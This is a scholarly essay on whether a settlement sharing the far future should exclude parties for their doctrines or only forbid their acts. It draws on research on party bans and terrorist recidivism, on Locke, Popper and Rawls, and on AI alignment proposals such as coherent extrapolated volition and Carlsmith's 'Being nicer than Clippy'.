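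Most of these surveys ask about a small, unpopular group. Tilley, Bejan and Hobolt (2026), in *Partisan (In)Tolerance and Affective Polarization*, instead studied two parties of roughly equal strength. In July 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 4,127 people in Britain about a disruptive protest, a politician whom a social media company might ban, and a controversial politician invited to speak in a school. Half read a version about Labour and half read an otherwise identical version about the Conservatives. Labour supporters were 23 percentage points more likely to want the protest banned when it was Conservative, and Conservatives were 15 points more likely to want it banned when it was Labour. The gaps in the other two scenarios were also around 20 points.

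People who endorsed free speech for everyone in the abstract wanted fewer bans overall, but the gap between the two sides was just as large among them, and it was larger among people who strongly disliked the other party's supporters. Since the acts were identical, these respondents were applying the same rule inconsistently. The parties to a settlement might all sincerely accept a floor but notice mainly their opponents' breaches, which is a reason not to let them judge one another's compliance.

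### What happens after a party ban

Political scientists call it "militant democracy" when a democracy restricts the rights of those it considers its enemies. Banning a party is the most drastic such measure. A majority of the 195,405 people who answered the European Social Survey between 2002 and 2010 supported such bans in principle. Newer work finds more division. *The Party is Over*, a 2025 conference paper by Prada, reports survey experiments in 15 European democracies that varied a party's ideology, how undemocratic its proposals were, and how much support it had. Some people opposed a ban even on a party that openly called for overthrowing democracy. Opinions depended mainly on people's party loyalties and on how real they thought the danger was.

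Mares and Yang found in *How deep is public support for militant democracy?* that warnings of a political backlash substantially reduced German centrist voters' support for banning the AfD. People also judge a party and its supporters differently. In a German poll reported in osna.fm's *AfD Ban*, 54% called the party right-wing extremist, but only 5% said the same of the AfD supporters they knew personally. The article is a second-hand account of the poll, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

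It is harder to find out whether bans achieve anything. Casal Bértoa and Bourne's *Prescribing Democracy?* compared Germany, Spain and Turkey, including some of the German and Spanish regions. After a ban on an important party, more votes moved between parties at the next elections, and fewer parties shared the vote. Their openDemocracy article, *To ban or not to ban, that is the question*, explains that the banned party's voters must either stay at home or settle for the nearest alternative. These results show where the votes went, but give little evidence of whether the voters or politicians changed their aims.

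Bale (2007), in *Are Bans on Political Parties Bound to Turn Out Badly?*, compared Turkey, Spain and Belgium. In Belgium, the far-right party Vlaams Blok won about 24% of the vote for the Flemish parliament in 2004. Later that year, the courts convicted organisations linked to the party of racism, which threatened its state funding but did not formally ban it. The party re-formed as Vlaams Belang, whose vote fell to about 6% in 2014 and recovered to about 23% in 2024. A more moderate nationalist party had taken many of its voters by 2014, so the fall is hard to attribute to the convictions.

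In Turkey, Refah's politicians regrouped as the Virtue Party, which the Constitutional Court dissolved in 2001. One wing then founded the AKP, which called itself conservative rather than Islamist, promoted membership of the European Union and won the 2002 election with about 34% of the vote. For several years the movement's doctrine seemed to be moderating under legal pressure, but Turkey then became much less democratic under the AKP's leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Schmotz and Gerschewski, in *Is Militant Democracy Effective?* (2026), mention a view that the bans contributed to this decline.

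Spain's Supreme Court banned the Basque separatist party Batasuna in 2003 for being part of ETA, an armed group that had killed more than 800 people. Spanish courts then banned a series of new parties and electoral lists as its successors. In 2011 the same movement founded Sortu, whose statutes rejected ETA's violence, and the Constitutional Court allowed it to register in 2012. ETA had by then announced the end of its armed campaign. The movement still wants an independent Basque state.

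The Spanish case is the best support here for act-based rules. Other separatist parties stayed legal throughout, so the state's objection was to the party's part in violence and not to separatism, and the movement did give up violence. But the police had also repeatedly arrested ETA's leaders, and many Basques were sick of the killing, so nobody can say how much the ban contributed.

Even with many more cases, a simple comparison between banned parties and others would be misleading, because governments do not choose their targets at random. Bourne (2011), in *Terrorism and Political Parties*, concluded that the Spanish ban fits the hypothesis that democracies ban a party when other ways of marginalising it have failed. If so, banned parties would be unusually resilient, and bans would look less effective than they are. Selection can also make bans look more effective than they are. West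 Germany's tiny Communist Party, banned in 1956, might have faded anyway. According to The Loop's *Why democracies ban extremist organisations*, many German far-right groups that meet the legal criteria for a ban never receive one. Those groups would make a natural comparison, but only if researchers could work out why the government had not banned them.

Schmotz and Gerschewski call their paper the first statistical test of party bans across a large number of cases. It follows democracies from 1945 to 2024 and compares public confidence in institutions, gradual declines in the quality of democracy, and outright collapse. These outcomes show how the state fares, but someone designing a settlement would also want to know what became of the excluded party's aims, and there is less evidence on that. In a 2025 thesis at Central European University, Heckhausen showed arguments about militant democracy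 to a random subset of 605 Germans and found no significant effect on support for the AfD. A sample of that size could easily miss a modest effect, and reading about a ban is a poor guide to the effects of living under one.

### Leaving violence and keeping the belief

Researchers on terrorism distinguish disengagement (giving up violence) from deradicalisation (giving up the beliefs that justified it). A settlement that forbids only acts would require disengagement but not deradicalisation. Marsden points out that some people use violence without holding radical beliefs, and not everyone with radical beliefs turns to terrorism.

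Former terrorists' autobiographies suggest that most of them left for reasons other than a change of belief. According to *The London Bridge knife attacker was a bad risk for release*, an article by researchers who studied these autobiographies, only 16% of decisions to leave came from lost faith in the ideology. Far more often, people were disillusioned with the group's leaders or strategy, tired of their daily tasks, or burned out.

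*Returning to the Fight*, by Altier, Boyle and Horgan, analysed 185 periods of involvement in terrorism described in 87 autobiographies by people from more than 70 groups. Those who still held radical beliefs after leaving, or still knew people involved in terrorism, were more likely to return. Marriage, children and work did not generally make return less likely once the researchers had allowed for beliefs and contacts. The overall rate of return was fairly high, similar to the rate at which ordinary criminals reoffend. Autobiographies are an unusual sample, however, because people with long or repeated involvement have more to write about than those who left early.

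Studies of criminal records find much lower rates. Vande Velde and Mine (2026), in *Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium*, followed 407 people convicted of terrorism offences in Belgium between 2006 and 2024. Ten of them, or 2.5%, had a later terrorism conviction. Seventy-six, or 18.7%, had a later conviction of any kind. The first new offence was a traffic violation for more than half of these 76. Most other studies put the rate of new terrorism offences between 1% and 5%.

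The Belgian figure may be too low. The records do not show when people were in prison, so the researchers had to count prison time as time in which someone could have reoffended. They also excluded 208 people convicted in their absence, some of whom may have died or still been fighting abroad. About 120 of the people they included were convicted only since 2018, which left less time for a new offence and a trial. The rate also depends on whether reoffending means a new arrest, a new conviction or a return to the old group, and ICCT's *Re-Offending by Released Terrorist Prisoners* (2022) argues that nobody can analyse reoffending properly without first defining it.

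Even an accurate figure would not show how many of these people had kept their beliefs, which criminal records do not include, or what they would have done without the police watching them. Programmes that try to change militants' minds are hard to evaluate for similar reasons. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, reviewed work published since 2017 and found that many programmes appear to have positive effects and that relapse seems to be uncommon. But if few people relapse anyway, a programme that did nothing would also have a low relapse rate. Measuring a programme's effect requires a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and governments rarely assign dangerous prisoners to programmes at random.

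The few who return to terrorism can be especially dangerous. Hacker and Pisoiu (2024), in *Doing it again*, examined jihadi attacks in Europe between 2014 and 2022 and found that repeat offenders were disproportionately likely to attack with other experienced terrorists.

Altier and colleagues found that the high rate of return did not apply when a whole group chose to disarm, which is particularly relevant to a settlement. Someone who leaves a violent group on his own still has friends in it who may want him back, whereas after a collective decision there is no armed group to rejoin. In Northern Ireland, for example, the 1998 peace agreement did not require republicans to stop wanting a united Ireland, and it let them continue to pursue one through votes. In two studies of people convicted over the conflict, 3% to 3.6% were later convicted of paramilitary crimes. But the agreement did not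 bind those who rejected it, and four months after the parties signed it, a republican splinter group killed 29 people with a bomb in Omagh.

Most of these groups used violence to achieve another goal, such as a state or a change of government. Their doctrines permitted violence, or required it until they had won. None of the studies looks separately at people for whom killing was itself the goal, so they don't show whether someone whose doctrine is to commit the forbidden act could obey a rule against it.

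### From citizens to powerful parties

In a survey of Danes, some 59% would have let neo-Nazis demonstrate, knowing that the police would be there, but only 31% would have let them speak in schools. Support would probably fall further if the question were about letting them settle a galaxy. The survey also suggests that many Danes wanted to tolerate a group while watching it closely, as a settlement with a guardian on every probe would do. While 61% would have let Islamic fundamentalists demonstrate, only 17% opposed making it easier for the police to tap their phones.

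Tilley and colleagues discuss a distinction by the philosopher Rainer Forst that helps explain why results about weak groups may not apply to groups of equal power. A strong majority can tolerate a minority by giving it permission, and can withdraw that permission if the minority grows. Groups of equal power need a kind of tolerance that does not depend on who is stronger. The groups in the British experiment were closer to equal power than those in the Danish one, and the British results are less encouraging. Even so, neither British party could permanently exclude the other, and each expected to lose an election eventually.

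Public opinion might not decide the terms of a settlement. Capoccia describes a study by Gibson which found that, during the protests against the Vietnam War, American states with more tolerant publics passed more repressive laws against campus protest. One possible reason is that tolerance encourages protest until legislators react to the disruption. Leaders negotiating a settlement could likewise be stricter or more lenient than the people they represent.

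The evidence on party bans applies least well to a settlement of the long-term future. Sortu's founders and the AKP's both stood to gain legal status and votes by changing. A settlement would offer neither kind of reward unless the parties to it allocated space in stages.

People also leave violent groups partly because they get tired, and Altier and colleagues found that they are less likely to return as they grow older. Digital minds might not tire or age. The Belgian records cover less than two decades, and even a low rate of relapse could lead to many relapses over a much longer period. If each party to a settlement had a 1% chance of breaking the floor in any century, regardless of what it had done before, about 63% of the parties would have broken it at least once after 10,000 years. The 1% is only an illustration, and the true figure could be far lower for parties that design their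 successors to keep the agreement.

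## Philosophical arguments about tolerating intolerant doctrines

The English philosopher John Locke published *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) after more than a century of religious war and persecution in Europe. He argued that governments exist to protect life, liberty, health and property, not to save souls. They may punish people for injuring others, but not for believing something false. Yet he also refused toleration to several groups because of their beliefs, so both those who would forbid only acts and those who would exclude value systems can cite him.

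### Whether force can change belief

Locke thought that no penalty could make anyone believe anything. A threat of prison may send a man to a different church, but he will be a hypocrite there, and God does not accept worship from hypocrites. A ruler therefore cannot save people by persecuting them.

Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, found a gap in this argument within a year. In *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690), he granted that force cannot convince anybody by itself, but said it can help "indirectly and at a distance" by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. Most people, he observed, get their religion from their upbringing or from someone they admire, then grow fond of it because it is theirs and will not listen to anything against it. A moderate penalty might make them wonder whether their religion was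 worth the trouble. Proast ruled out burning, maiming and starving people, partly because such cruelty makes victims and bystanders detest the persecutor's religion.

Locke replied in three more letters. According to John William Tate, Locke gave up the argument that persecution is irrational but believed he had other arguments for toleration. In *A third letter for toleration*, Locke pointed out that Proast's penalties would stop as soon as a person conformed outwardly, and that nothing is easier than professing a belief in words. Proast had conceded that anyone who kept refusing to submit to mild penalties "must at last fall under the stroke" of the sword.

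Locke's argument counts against a settlement that offers people galaxies for renouncing a doctrine, because many would renounce it while still believing it. It does not count against keeping territory from believers in slavery so that they never own slaves, because this protection does not depend on changing their minds. Locke's premise might also be false of digital minds if, as Forethought expects, people learn to alter the beliefs of these minds precisely. Anyone who objected to such alterations would need a different argument.

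### Fallible judges who stand to gain

Locke had an argument against religious coercion that applies even if penalties can change minds. Rulers disagree about religion, and he thought that at most one religion was true. If every ruler imposed his own, most of the world would be led into error, and people would owe their salvation to their place of birth. Since "the religion of every prince is orthodox to himself", letting Geneva's rulers suppress worship they consider false also lets rulers elsewhere suppress Protestants.

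In *Locke on Toleration*, Mack reads Locke as asking what people would agree to, and as arguing that nobody who cared about salvation would rationally authorise a ruler to use force against them over religion. The parties to a settlement could reason in the same way. Each might be certain that the others' doctrines are false and still reject a rule against false doctrines, because it could not be sure of being the one to decide which doctrines are false. This reason would not apply to a party strong enough to dictate the terms.

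Proast answered that a ruler has authority to promote only the true religion. He argued that if a ruler promotes a false one by mistake, dissenters suffer "some tolerable Inconveniences" and at least think harder about what they believe. This is a fair point when the penalty is a small fine, but it does not apply when the penalty is the permanent loss of a galaxy.

Those who judge whether a doctrine should be excluded may also gain from excluding it. Locke describes a few destitute Christians who arrive in a pagan country, where the inhabitants feed and house them. The two groups live in peace until the ruler converts and the Christians become the strongest party. The Christians then drive the pagans off their land in the name of ending idolatry, using religion as a pretext for greed. In a settlement among ten parties with equal shares, excluding one would raise each remaining party's share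 from 10% to about 11%, and excluding three would raise it to about 14%.

The people who draw up a list of forbidden acts are fallible and self-interested too. A list written in Locke's lifetime might well have banned blasphemy and allowed slavery. Still, a party usually loses only one practice when an act is mistakenly banned, whereas it loses everything when it is mistakenly excluded.

However, the parties' fallibility does not establish whether wrongly excluding a doctrine is worse than wrongly tolerating it. If they are too unsure of themselves to condemn a doctrine, its followers may go on to harm victims throughout a galaxy. The argument from fallibility is strongest when a single powerful judge gains from the verdict, and much weaker when parties with opposed interests and beliefs have all reached the same verdict independently.

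### Proof and the chance of reform

Acts are usually easier to prove than beliefs. A woman accused of keeping slaves can let inspectors search her house, but she has no similar way to answer a charge that she secretly approves of slavery. Locke wanted the law to treat a seditious sermon the same as a seditious speech in a market, and to hold each person responsible only for his own actions.

Acts could stop being easier to check than beliefs. A victim in a distant star system might be a program on a sealed computer, and an inspector would have to decide whether it was suffering. Reading a digital mind's beliefs might be quicker. The case for judging acts would then have to rest on the moral claim that a believer who has hurt nobody has done nothing to deserve to be excluded.

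Leaving a doctrine alone may also allow it to soften. Locke blamed sedition on oppression. If the law barred people with black hair or grey eyes from trading and from fair trials, he wrote, they would unite and become as dangerous as any sect. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, similarly predicted in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that an intolerant sect living under a just constitution will tend to lose its intolerance, because people who benefit from such a constitution tend to become loyal to it. He made exceptions for sects that are strong enough at the start to impose their will or that grow too fast for loyalty to develop.

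Yascha Mounk offers some evidence for this optimism in Persuasion's *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*. Fifty years ago a large majority of Americans thought gay sex and interracial marriage were deeply immoral. A large majority now supports same-sex marriage and does not object to interracial marriage, although the law never silenced those who disagreed. But these Americans worked, argued and raised children alongside people with different views, unlike members of the closed Mormon fundamentalist communities that still practise polygamy.

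A sect that receives its own star system fails Rawls's first condition, because it can impose its will at once on anyone born there. If it also designs successors who cannot change their minds, it has no prospect of reform.

### Doctrines as predictions

Locke called some Catholic, Jewish and pagan beliefs "false and absurd" but harmless, because they had no bearing on other people's rights. He refused toleration only to groups whose beliefs he expected to affect their conduct.

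| Whom Locke would not tolerate | What he expected of them | A comparable party to a settlement |
|---|---|---|
| People who teach that promises to heretics do not bind | They will break their word to everyone outside their church | A party whose doctrine allows it to break agreements with outsiders |
| People who claim authority over others because they are the faithful | They will seize power and property | A party that believes all territory belongs to it |
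| People who will not teach that others deserve toleration | They will behave well only until they are strong | A party that accepts the floor as a temporary truce |
| Members of a church whose head is a foreign ruler | They will serve him against their own government | A party that takes orders from a rival |
| Atheists | Oaths will not hold them | Any party that the others think incapable of keeping a promise |

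Locke's expectation about atheists was mistaken. Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant philosopher, had already argued in the 1680s that a society of atheists could be orderly, and atheists today keep contracts as other people do. Rawls thought more historical experience would have changed Locke's mind. Locke also lived among very few open atheists, so he had little evidence for his judgment about all of them. The parties to a settlement might know equally little about some of the minds they are judging.

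A doctrine can help predict who will break the floor and still be a poor reason to exclude its followers. Suppose that 2% of all parties would break the floor, and that followers of a certain doctrine are ten times as likely to do so. Then 20% of the followers would break it, and excluding them all would shut out four harmless parties for each dangerous one. If a doctrine requires the forbidden act and its followers are strict, perhaps 90% would break the floor, and exclusion would shut out nine dangerous parties for each harmless one. These numbers are invented, but they show why a doctrine that merely permits an act gives much weaker grounds for exclusion than one that requires it. Even a 90% rate might justify only closer inspection, if inspection works.

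Promise-keeping is a special case because a settlement is itself a promise. If a party openly believes that agreements with outsiders do not bind it, the others have reason to doubt that it will keep the settlement, even if the rest of its doctrine is gentle. An AI guardian that prevented violations would make trust less important, but the parties would first have to trust one another enough to build it.

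The suspicion that a group is peaceful only until it can take over is harder to test. Locke thought that some sects "only ask leave to be tolerated" until they are strong enough, and the European judges had the same worry about the Welfare Party. But if peaceful behaviour counts as evidence of patience, the group can do nothing to clear itself. Locke partly avoided this problem by looking at what a sect taught about its own rights over other people. If star systems are easy to defend, waiting may not help a group conquer its neighbours, though the group would already have power over its own inhabitants.

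### What Popper's note allows

The philosopher Karl Popper introduced the "paradox of tolerance" in a footnote to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that unlimited tolerance destroys itself, because the intolerant will defeat a society that will not defend itself against them. People often quote only this argument, but Popper also makes more specific claims in the note.

Popper writes that suppressing intolerant philosophies "would certainly be most unwise" as long as argument and public opinion can keep them in check. But he claims a right to suppress them, by force if necessary, because their leaders may forbid followers to listen to arguments and teach them to reply with "fists or pistols". He holds that any movement that preaches intolerance places itself outside the law, and he would treat incitement to intolerance and persecution as a crime, like incitement to murder,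 kidnapping or the revival of the slave trade.

Popper's argument does not apply to someone who privately believes that slavery is right. He would intervene when people advocate or organise, and he advises restraint until then. He was also discussing how a society may defend itself, not who deserves a share of its wealth.

It is unclear how much advocacy Popper wanted to forbid. Mounk's article in Persuasion argues that he would repress only people who use, teach or threaten violence, and cites his lifelong fear of unchecked rulers. This reading fits the middle of the footnote better than the end, where Popper says incitement to revive the slave trade should be a crime. People can campaign for that peacefully, with petitions and votes. Mounk says the footnote could be clearer. On his reading, Popper's view is close to the law on incitement to genocide. If Popper also meant to forbid some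 peaceful advocacy, his view is closer to Article 4 of the racial discrimination convention, which bans racist organisations.

Popper's reasoning supports arguments both for and against suppressing an intolerant remote colony. A colony that blocked all outside messages would be forbidding its members to hear arguments, and public opinion elsewhere could not restrain it. Popper thought suppression might become necessary under these conditions. But he wanted to save the tolerant from destruction, and a colony that cannot conquer anyone does not threaten its neighbours. The people at risk are its own dissenters, whom he does not discuss in the footnote.

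### Rawls and Quong on the intolerant

Some people think that anyone who denies others equal standing loses the right to claim it. Locke thought this about those who would not teach toleration. In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls agreed that an intolerant sect cannot complain if others refuse to tolerate it, because people may complain only about violations of principles they accept themselves. But he denied that this entitles others to suppress the sect, since just citizens must still act on their own principles, including equal liberty.

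Rawls argued that the tolerant may restrict an intolerant sect only when they "sincerely and with reason" believe that they and the institutions of liberty are in danger. Fear is not enough, because for Rawls the judgement must rest on evidence and ways of reasoning that everyone could accept. A court could not meet this standard by showing that a doctrine is hateful.

In *Political Liberalism*, first published in 1993, Rawls (2005) asked how people with very different religions and philosophies could support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. Some doctrines reject basic democratic freedoms and cannot be part of such an agreement. In a footnote, he wrote that society has the practical task of containing these doctrines, "like war and disease", so that they do not overturn political justice. He did not say what containment allows, and measures to contain disease range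 from handwashing to quarantine.

Jonathan Quong's *The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens* (2004) considers citizens who reject the idea that people are free and equal, or that society should be a fair system of cooperation. It argues that they keep the normal rights and benefits of citizenship but have no right to use them for unreasonable ends. On this view, a racist keeps his vote and his right to a fair trial, but freedom of association does not entitle him to organise people to take away their neighbours' rights. The clauses against the abuse of rights in human rights treaties work similarly.

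As with those clauses, much depends on who judges the aim. A share of the future also has many uses, since the territory where a group could build a slave market also gives its children somewhere to live. Quong's reasoning seems to favour giving the group a share and forbidding the slave market. It might also justify stopping the group from building a political movement for slavery, which a purely act-based floor would allow.

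In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls turned to whole societies and argued that liberal peoples should tolerate some nonliberal ones, which he called "decent". Tolerating them meant treating them as equal members of international society, as well as not attacking them. A decent people has no aggressive aims and respects a short list of human rights. These include the right to life, freedom from slavery and serfdom, some liberty of conscience, personal property, and the similar treatment of similar cases. As an example, Rawls imagined Kazanistan, a country where only Muslims may hold high office but people of other religions can worship freely.

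A people must do more than avoid forbidden acts to count as decent. Its officials must sincerely believe that its laws serve a common idea of justice, and its government must consult the groups that make up society. A country whose benevolent dictator respects human rights but gives his subjects no say does not meet this standard, though it may still defend itself. Only states that violate basic rights or pursue aggressive aims are "outlaw" states, which others may pressure and, in grave cases, invade.

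Rawls therefore used a roughly act-based test to decide whom to coerce and a more demanding test to decide whom to accept as an equal. Which test applies to a settlement depends, as with the Nicaragua judgment, on whether a share is more like a country's own territory or more like aid.

Critics such as Kok-Chor Tan have objected that when Rawls tolerates a people, he abandons the dissenters inside it. Rawls's main protection for them was a right to emigrate, which was also Mill's condition for leaving the Mormons alone, but that right does little for people who have no means of leaving.

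### Neutral aims and unequal effects

Rawls distinguished two ways a rule can avoid taking sides between doctrines, neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect. A government is neutral in aim if it does not set out to favour or hinder any particular doctrine. It is neutral in effect if it does nothing that makes people more likely to accept one doctrine than another, or if it compensates for any such influence. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible, since any lasting set of institutions will affect which doctrines gain followers.

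Locke illustrated the difference between forbidding an act and forbidding a form of worship with the example of killing calves. If a man may kill a calf for a feast, the law must let him kill one as a sacrifice. But if disease has destroyed the herds, a ruler may forbid all slaughter until they recover, even though this also stops the sacrifices. The law then forbids "the slaughter of calves" and not the worship. If a congregation wanted to sacrifice infants, Locke would stop it, because killing infants is also illegal outside worship.

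Three centuries later, the city of Hialeah, Florida, failed Locke's test when it banned the ritual killing of animals after followers of Santería, a religion that practises animal sacrifice, announced plans for a church there. The city still allowed hunting, pest extermination and kosher slaughter. In 1993 the US Supreme Court unanimously struck down the rules because the city had aimed them at a religion. The parties to a settlement could test each prohibition by asking whether they would have wanted it if nobody held the doctrine it burdens.

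A ban on killing is easy to justify. It doesn't restrict Quakers, but followers of a religion that commands them to kill anyone who leaves can no longer obey that command. Rawls wrote that a doctrine requiring the degradation of some people on racial grounds will conflict directly with justice, and that no society has room for every way of life. The ban protects victims, and he did not think its unequal effects made it unfair.

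Whether the rule tolerates this faith or excludes it depends partly on how much remains for its followers. One rough measure compares three values, each by the adherent's own lights. *V* is the value of a share with no rules, *W* is its value under the floor, and *U* is the value of having no share. The proportion of the benefit that the floor takes away is

(*V* − *W*) / (*V* − *U*).

If followers of the faith put these values at 100, 85 and 0, they lose 15% of the benefit under the floor, and it would be misleading to call them excluded. For a ruler who wants only to torment his enemies, the values might be 100, 2 and 0. He loses 98% under the floor, and his formal right to a share is worth almost nothing to him.

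A strict believer might even rank *W* below *U*, because he thinks signing away a divine command is worse than having no territory. He would then refuse the settlement without the others having excluded him. Locke advised people to refuse to do what their conscience forbids and to accept the legal penalty. He offered no comparable option to people whose conscience commands what the law forbids.

Granting exemptions based on this measure would be unwise because, as the Mormon case suggests, believers can overstate what they could never give up. Even a loss close to 100% is not quite the same as exclusion, because the cruel ruler's share remains available if he or his successors come to want something else.

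### Compromise with people who hold terrible values

The other parties also have to ask whether it would be wrong to sign an agreement with such a ruler. The philosopher Avishai Margalit argued in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010) that some deals are almost never permissible. According to Wendt's *The limits of compromise* (2024), Margalit calls a compromise rotten if it helps maintain an inhuman regime or if the other side consists of people who "undermine morality itself". His example of the second kind is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. He thought it was rotten mainly because Hitler signed it, and less because of its terms.

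Margalit allows an exception for saving lives. In 1944 Adolf Eichmann, an SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, offered to spare a million Hungarian Jews in return for ten thousand trucks. The Allies did not accept, but Margalit says that such a deal would not have been a rotten compromise.

Wendt thinks that compromise has no moral limits of its own. If killing, stealing or lying is wrong, so is accepting a compromise that involves it. To show this, he separates two steps in evaluating a proposal. A party first judges the proposal on its content, then considers whatever matters only because the parties disagree, such as whether each of them could have reason to accept the result. Propping up a cruel regime is already wrong at the first step, since it would be wrong even if everyone were in favour. He argues that the same is true of cooperating with someone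 like Hitler.

His view fits an act-based floor well. Ordinary prohibitions would rule out certain deals, much as a peremptory norm voids a treaty, so the parties would not need a special theory of whom to bargain with. His view also weakens the idea that negotiating with people who have terrible values is a distinctive wrong.

This support is only partial, however, because Wendt's thesis concerns where the limits on deals come from and leaves open what they are. He allows that a deal can be wrong because of who the partner is, and counts this among a proposal's ordinary faults. Someone who thinks that morality forbids cooperation with believers in slavery can therefore accept his thesis and still exclude them.

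Wendt also takes no position on whether a party must object to a wrong that only the other side would commit. The question matters because most parties to a settlement would never own slaves themselves, and would only be signing an agreement that gives territory to someone who might. They have a good answer to the charge of complicity if the agreement forbids slavery and somebody enforces it, but a much worse one if they know that nobody will check.

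Simon May, whom Wendt discusses, is stricter about deals that sacrifice racial equality. He would allow one only if it led to greater racial equality later, and not in exchange for peace or wealth. A temporary concession could meet this condition, but a permanent grant of territory to a racist state would be hard to justify this way.

Wendt also thinks that integrity can justify a party in refusing an otherwise good compromise that conflicts with its core commitments, but does not make accepting the compromise wrong. A community that cannot bear to sign a document alongside believers in slavery may therefore stay out, but its refusal gives it no claim to the territory that those believers would have received.

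Margalit gives some support to each approach. He objects to inhuman regimes mainly because of what they do to people, which fits an act-based floor. He also objects to partners who undermine morality, which is a reason to exclude some parties whatever they promise, most clearly a ruler whose goal is other people's suffering. The Eichmann example suggests that he would accept an agreement even with such a ruler if refusing it would lead to more deaths. But trading the trucks would have freed people the murderers already held, whereas granting a cruel ruler a star system could give him new victims. Before refusing him, the other parties would need to know what he could do to them, or to anyone he already controls, if they left him out.

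## Proposals for sharing the future after transformative AI

Locke and Rawls asked which doctrines an existing society should tolerate. Writers on advanced AI have asked a similar question about a future that a few programmers might shape for everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, wanted programmers choosing a goal for a superintelligent AI to leave nobody out, whatever people believed, and to forbid nothing in advance.

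### The wishes of all humanity

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed an AI that estimates what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. The AI would then act on whatever they would agree about. He illustrates "volition" with a simpler case, in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition is for box B.

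This process might remove a cruel wish without excluding the person who has it. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to stop hating anyone. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition, but this depends on Fred's wish to be better. Someone who had thought carefully about his hatred and was content with it would presumably keep it.

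In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would act only where people's volitions "cohere", meaning that many agree and few strongly object. A strong wish held by 10% of humanity might therefore cancel a weak wish held by 60%. He also suggested that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, though he was unsure whether programmers should build that in from the start.

Yudkowsky had several reasons for including everyone. The programmers are ordinary people with no special right to decide. To find a fair rule, he imagined members of al-Qaeda writing the program and sincerely wanting to avoid a terrible mistake. An American could not persuade them to consult only Americans, nor could they persuade an American to consult only Muslims, but each side might accept advice to consult everyone. Locke's remark that every ruler is orthodox to himself supports the same conclusion.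 Including everyone also gives people less reason to fight over who writes the program, and it avoids fixing one generation's morality forever. For example, Yudkowsky thought that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page that Yudkowsky edited, explains why "everyone" means living humans. Programmers who included animals might regret it, because nobody knows what an animal's extrapolated wishes would be. If living humans would, on reflection, want to protect animals, the AI will find that out anyway. Young children and isolated tribes count even though they have no power to object, because they will have to live in the resulting world.

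A commenter on the page doubted that equal weight was as natural a choice as it looked. Rich people might want influence to depend on present power, and others might want to count the dead or future generations. Equal weight would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so they would have a reason to resist it.

Yudkowsky admitted that including everyone could end badly. If only 20% of people cared about fairness, even after extrapolation, the other 80% might approve a rule that people may do anything with their own computers, including creating innocent minds and torturing them, since those voters would lose nothing by it. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to prevent it with a bill of rights, because he thought that would amount to taking over the world. He would allow only an off switch, which would let the programmers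 or a trusted "Last Judge" refuse to start the process but not steer it.

Arbital's page adds a more elaborate safeguard:

1. The AI extrapolates the volition of everyone alive.
2. It extrapolates the volition of the people who contributed to the project, and uses this only to accept or reject the first result.
3. If the answer is no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but ignores any part of a person's decision-making that would disregard other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
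4. The contributors' volition accepts or rejects the new result. If the answer is still no, the AI shuts down.

The third step is a value-based exclusion, since it discards motives because of what they would lead to, not because of anything the person has done. It is milder than excluding the person, whose other wishes still count. Its justification resembles Rawls's point about the intolerant sect, that people who would act without regard for others have no grounds to complain if others disregard that part of them. The proposal is otherwise very inclusive and reserves this step for cases in which the victims have no vote.

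### A chosen group instead

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, argues for extrapolating the volition of only a small group, at least at first, and suggests Nobel laureates other than Peace Prize winners. Scanning seven billion brains before switching on the AI might be impossible, and many people would refuse. A group of similar people would also agree more often, so the AI would be more likely to reach an answer. Finally, the post claims that laureates are less likely than the average person to turn out willing to torture the innocent.

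Replies on the forum objected that laureates stand out mainly for intelligence, which extrapolation is supposed to add anyway, and that great scientific work is not obviously a sign of good character. They also objected that people with similar backgrounds and unusually large egos could all go wrong in the same way. Another suggestion was to choose people by lottery. This would solve the scanning problem without judging anyone's values, but it would not address the fear that ordinary people are cruel.

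One participant in the discussion did not want the AI to extrapolate the wishes of psychopaths, suicidal fanatics and "jerks in general". Another replied that one person's jerk may be someone else's best friend, and that excluding people would bring back the conflicts that including everyone was meant to avoid. The first participant answered that people cooperate best with those whose goals are compatible, and that the wishes of excluded people might still count if those inside cared about them. This protects people who have friends in the chosen group, but not those whom everyone in it dislikes.

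The same participant said we can hope, but do not know, that people are decent once they have thought for long enough. That is fair, because nobody can extrapolate anyone's volition, so both sides were guessing at the result.

### Carlsmith's paperclip lovers

Coherent extrapolated volition concerns what humanity would want together, while the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* concerns how people who want different things should treat one another. Clippy is an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips and kills everyone to use their atoms. According to Carlsmith, people who fear such an AI usually conflate two worries. One is that it will kill people, steal from them or overthrow their governments. The other is that its values will decide how most of the universe's resources are used, so that the future contains almost nothing worthwhile.

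To separate these worries, Carlsmith imagines a group of humans who love paperclips. They obey the law, treat their neighbours kindly and spend their own money on paperclips, which they store behind their houses. A liberal society has no reason to interfere with them, any more than with stamp collectors or Mormons. Carlsmith calls wishes about what other people do with what is properly theirs "meddling preferences". He thinks such wishes do not justify coercion, even when the people who hold them are right that the resources could do more good elsewhere.

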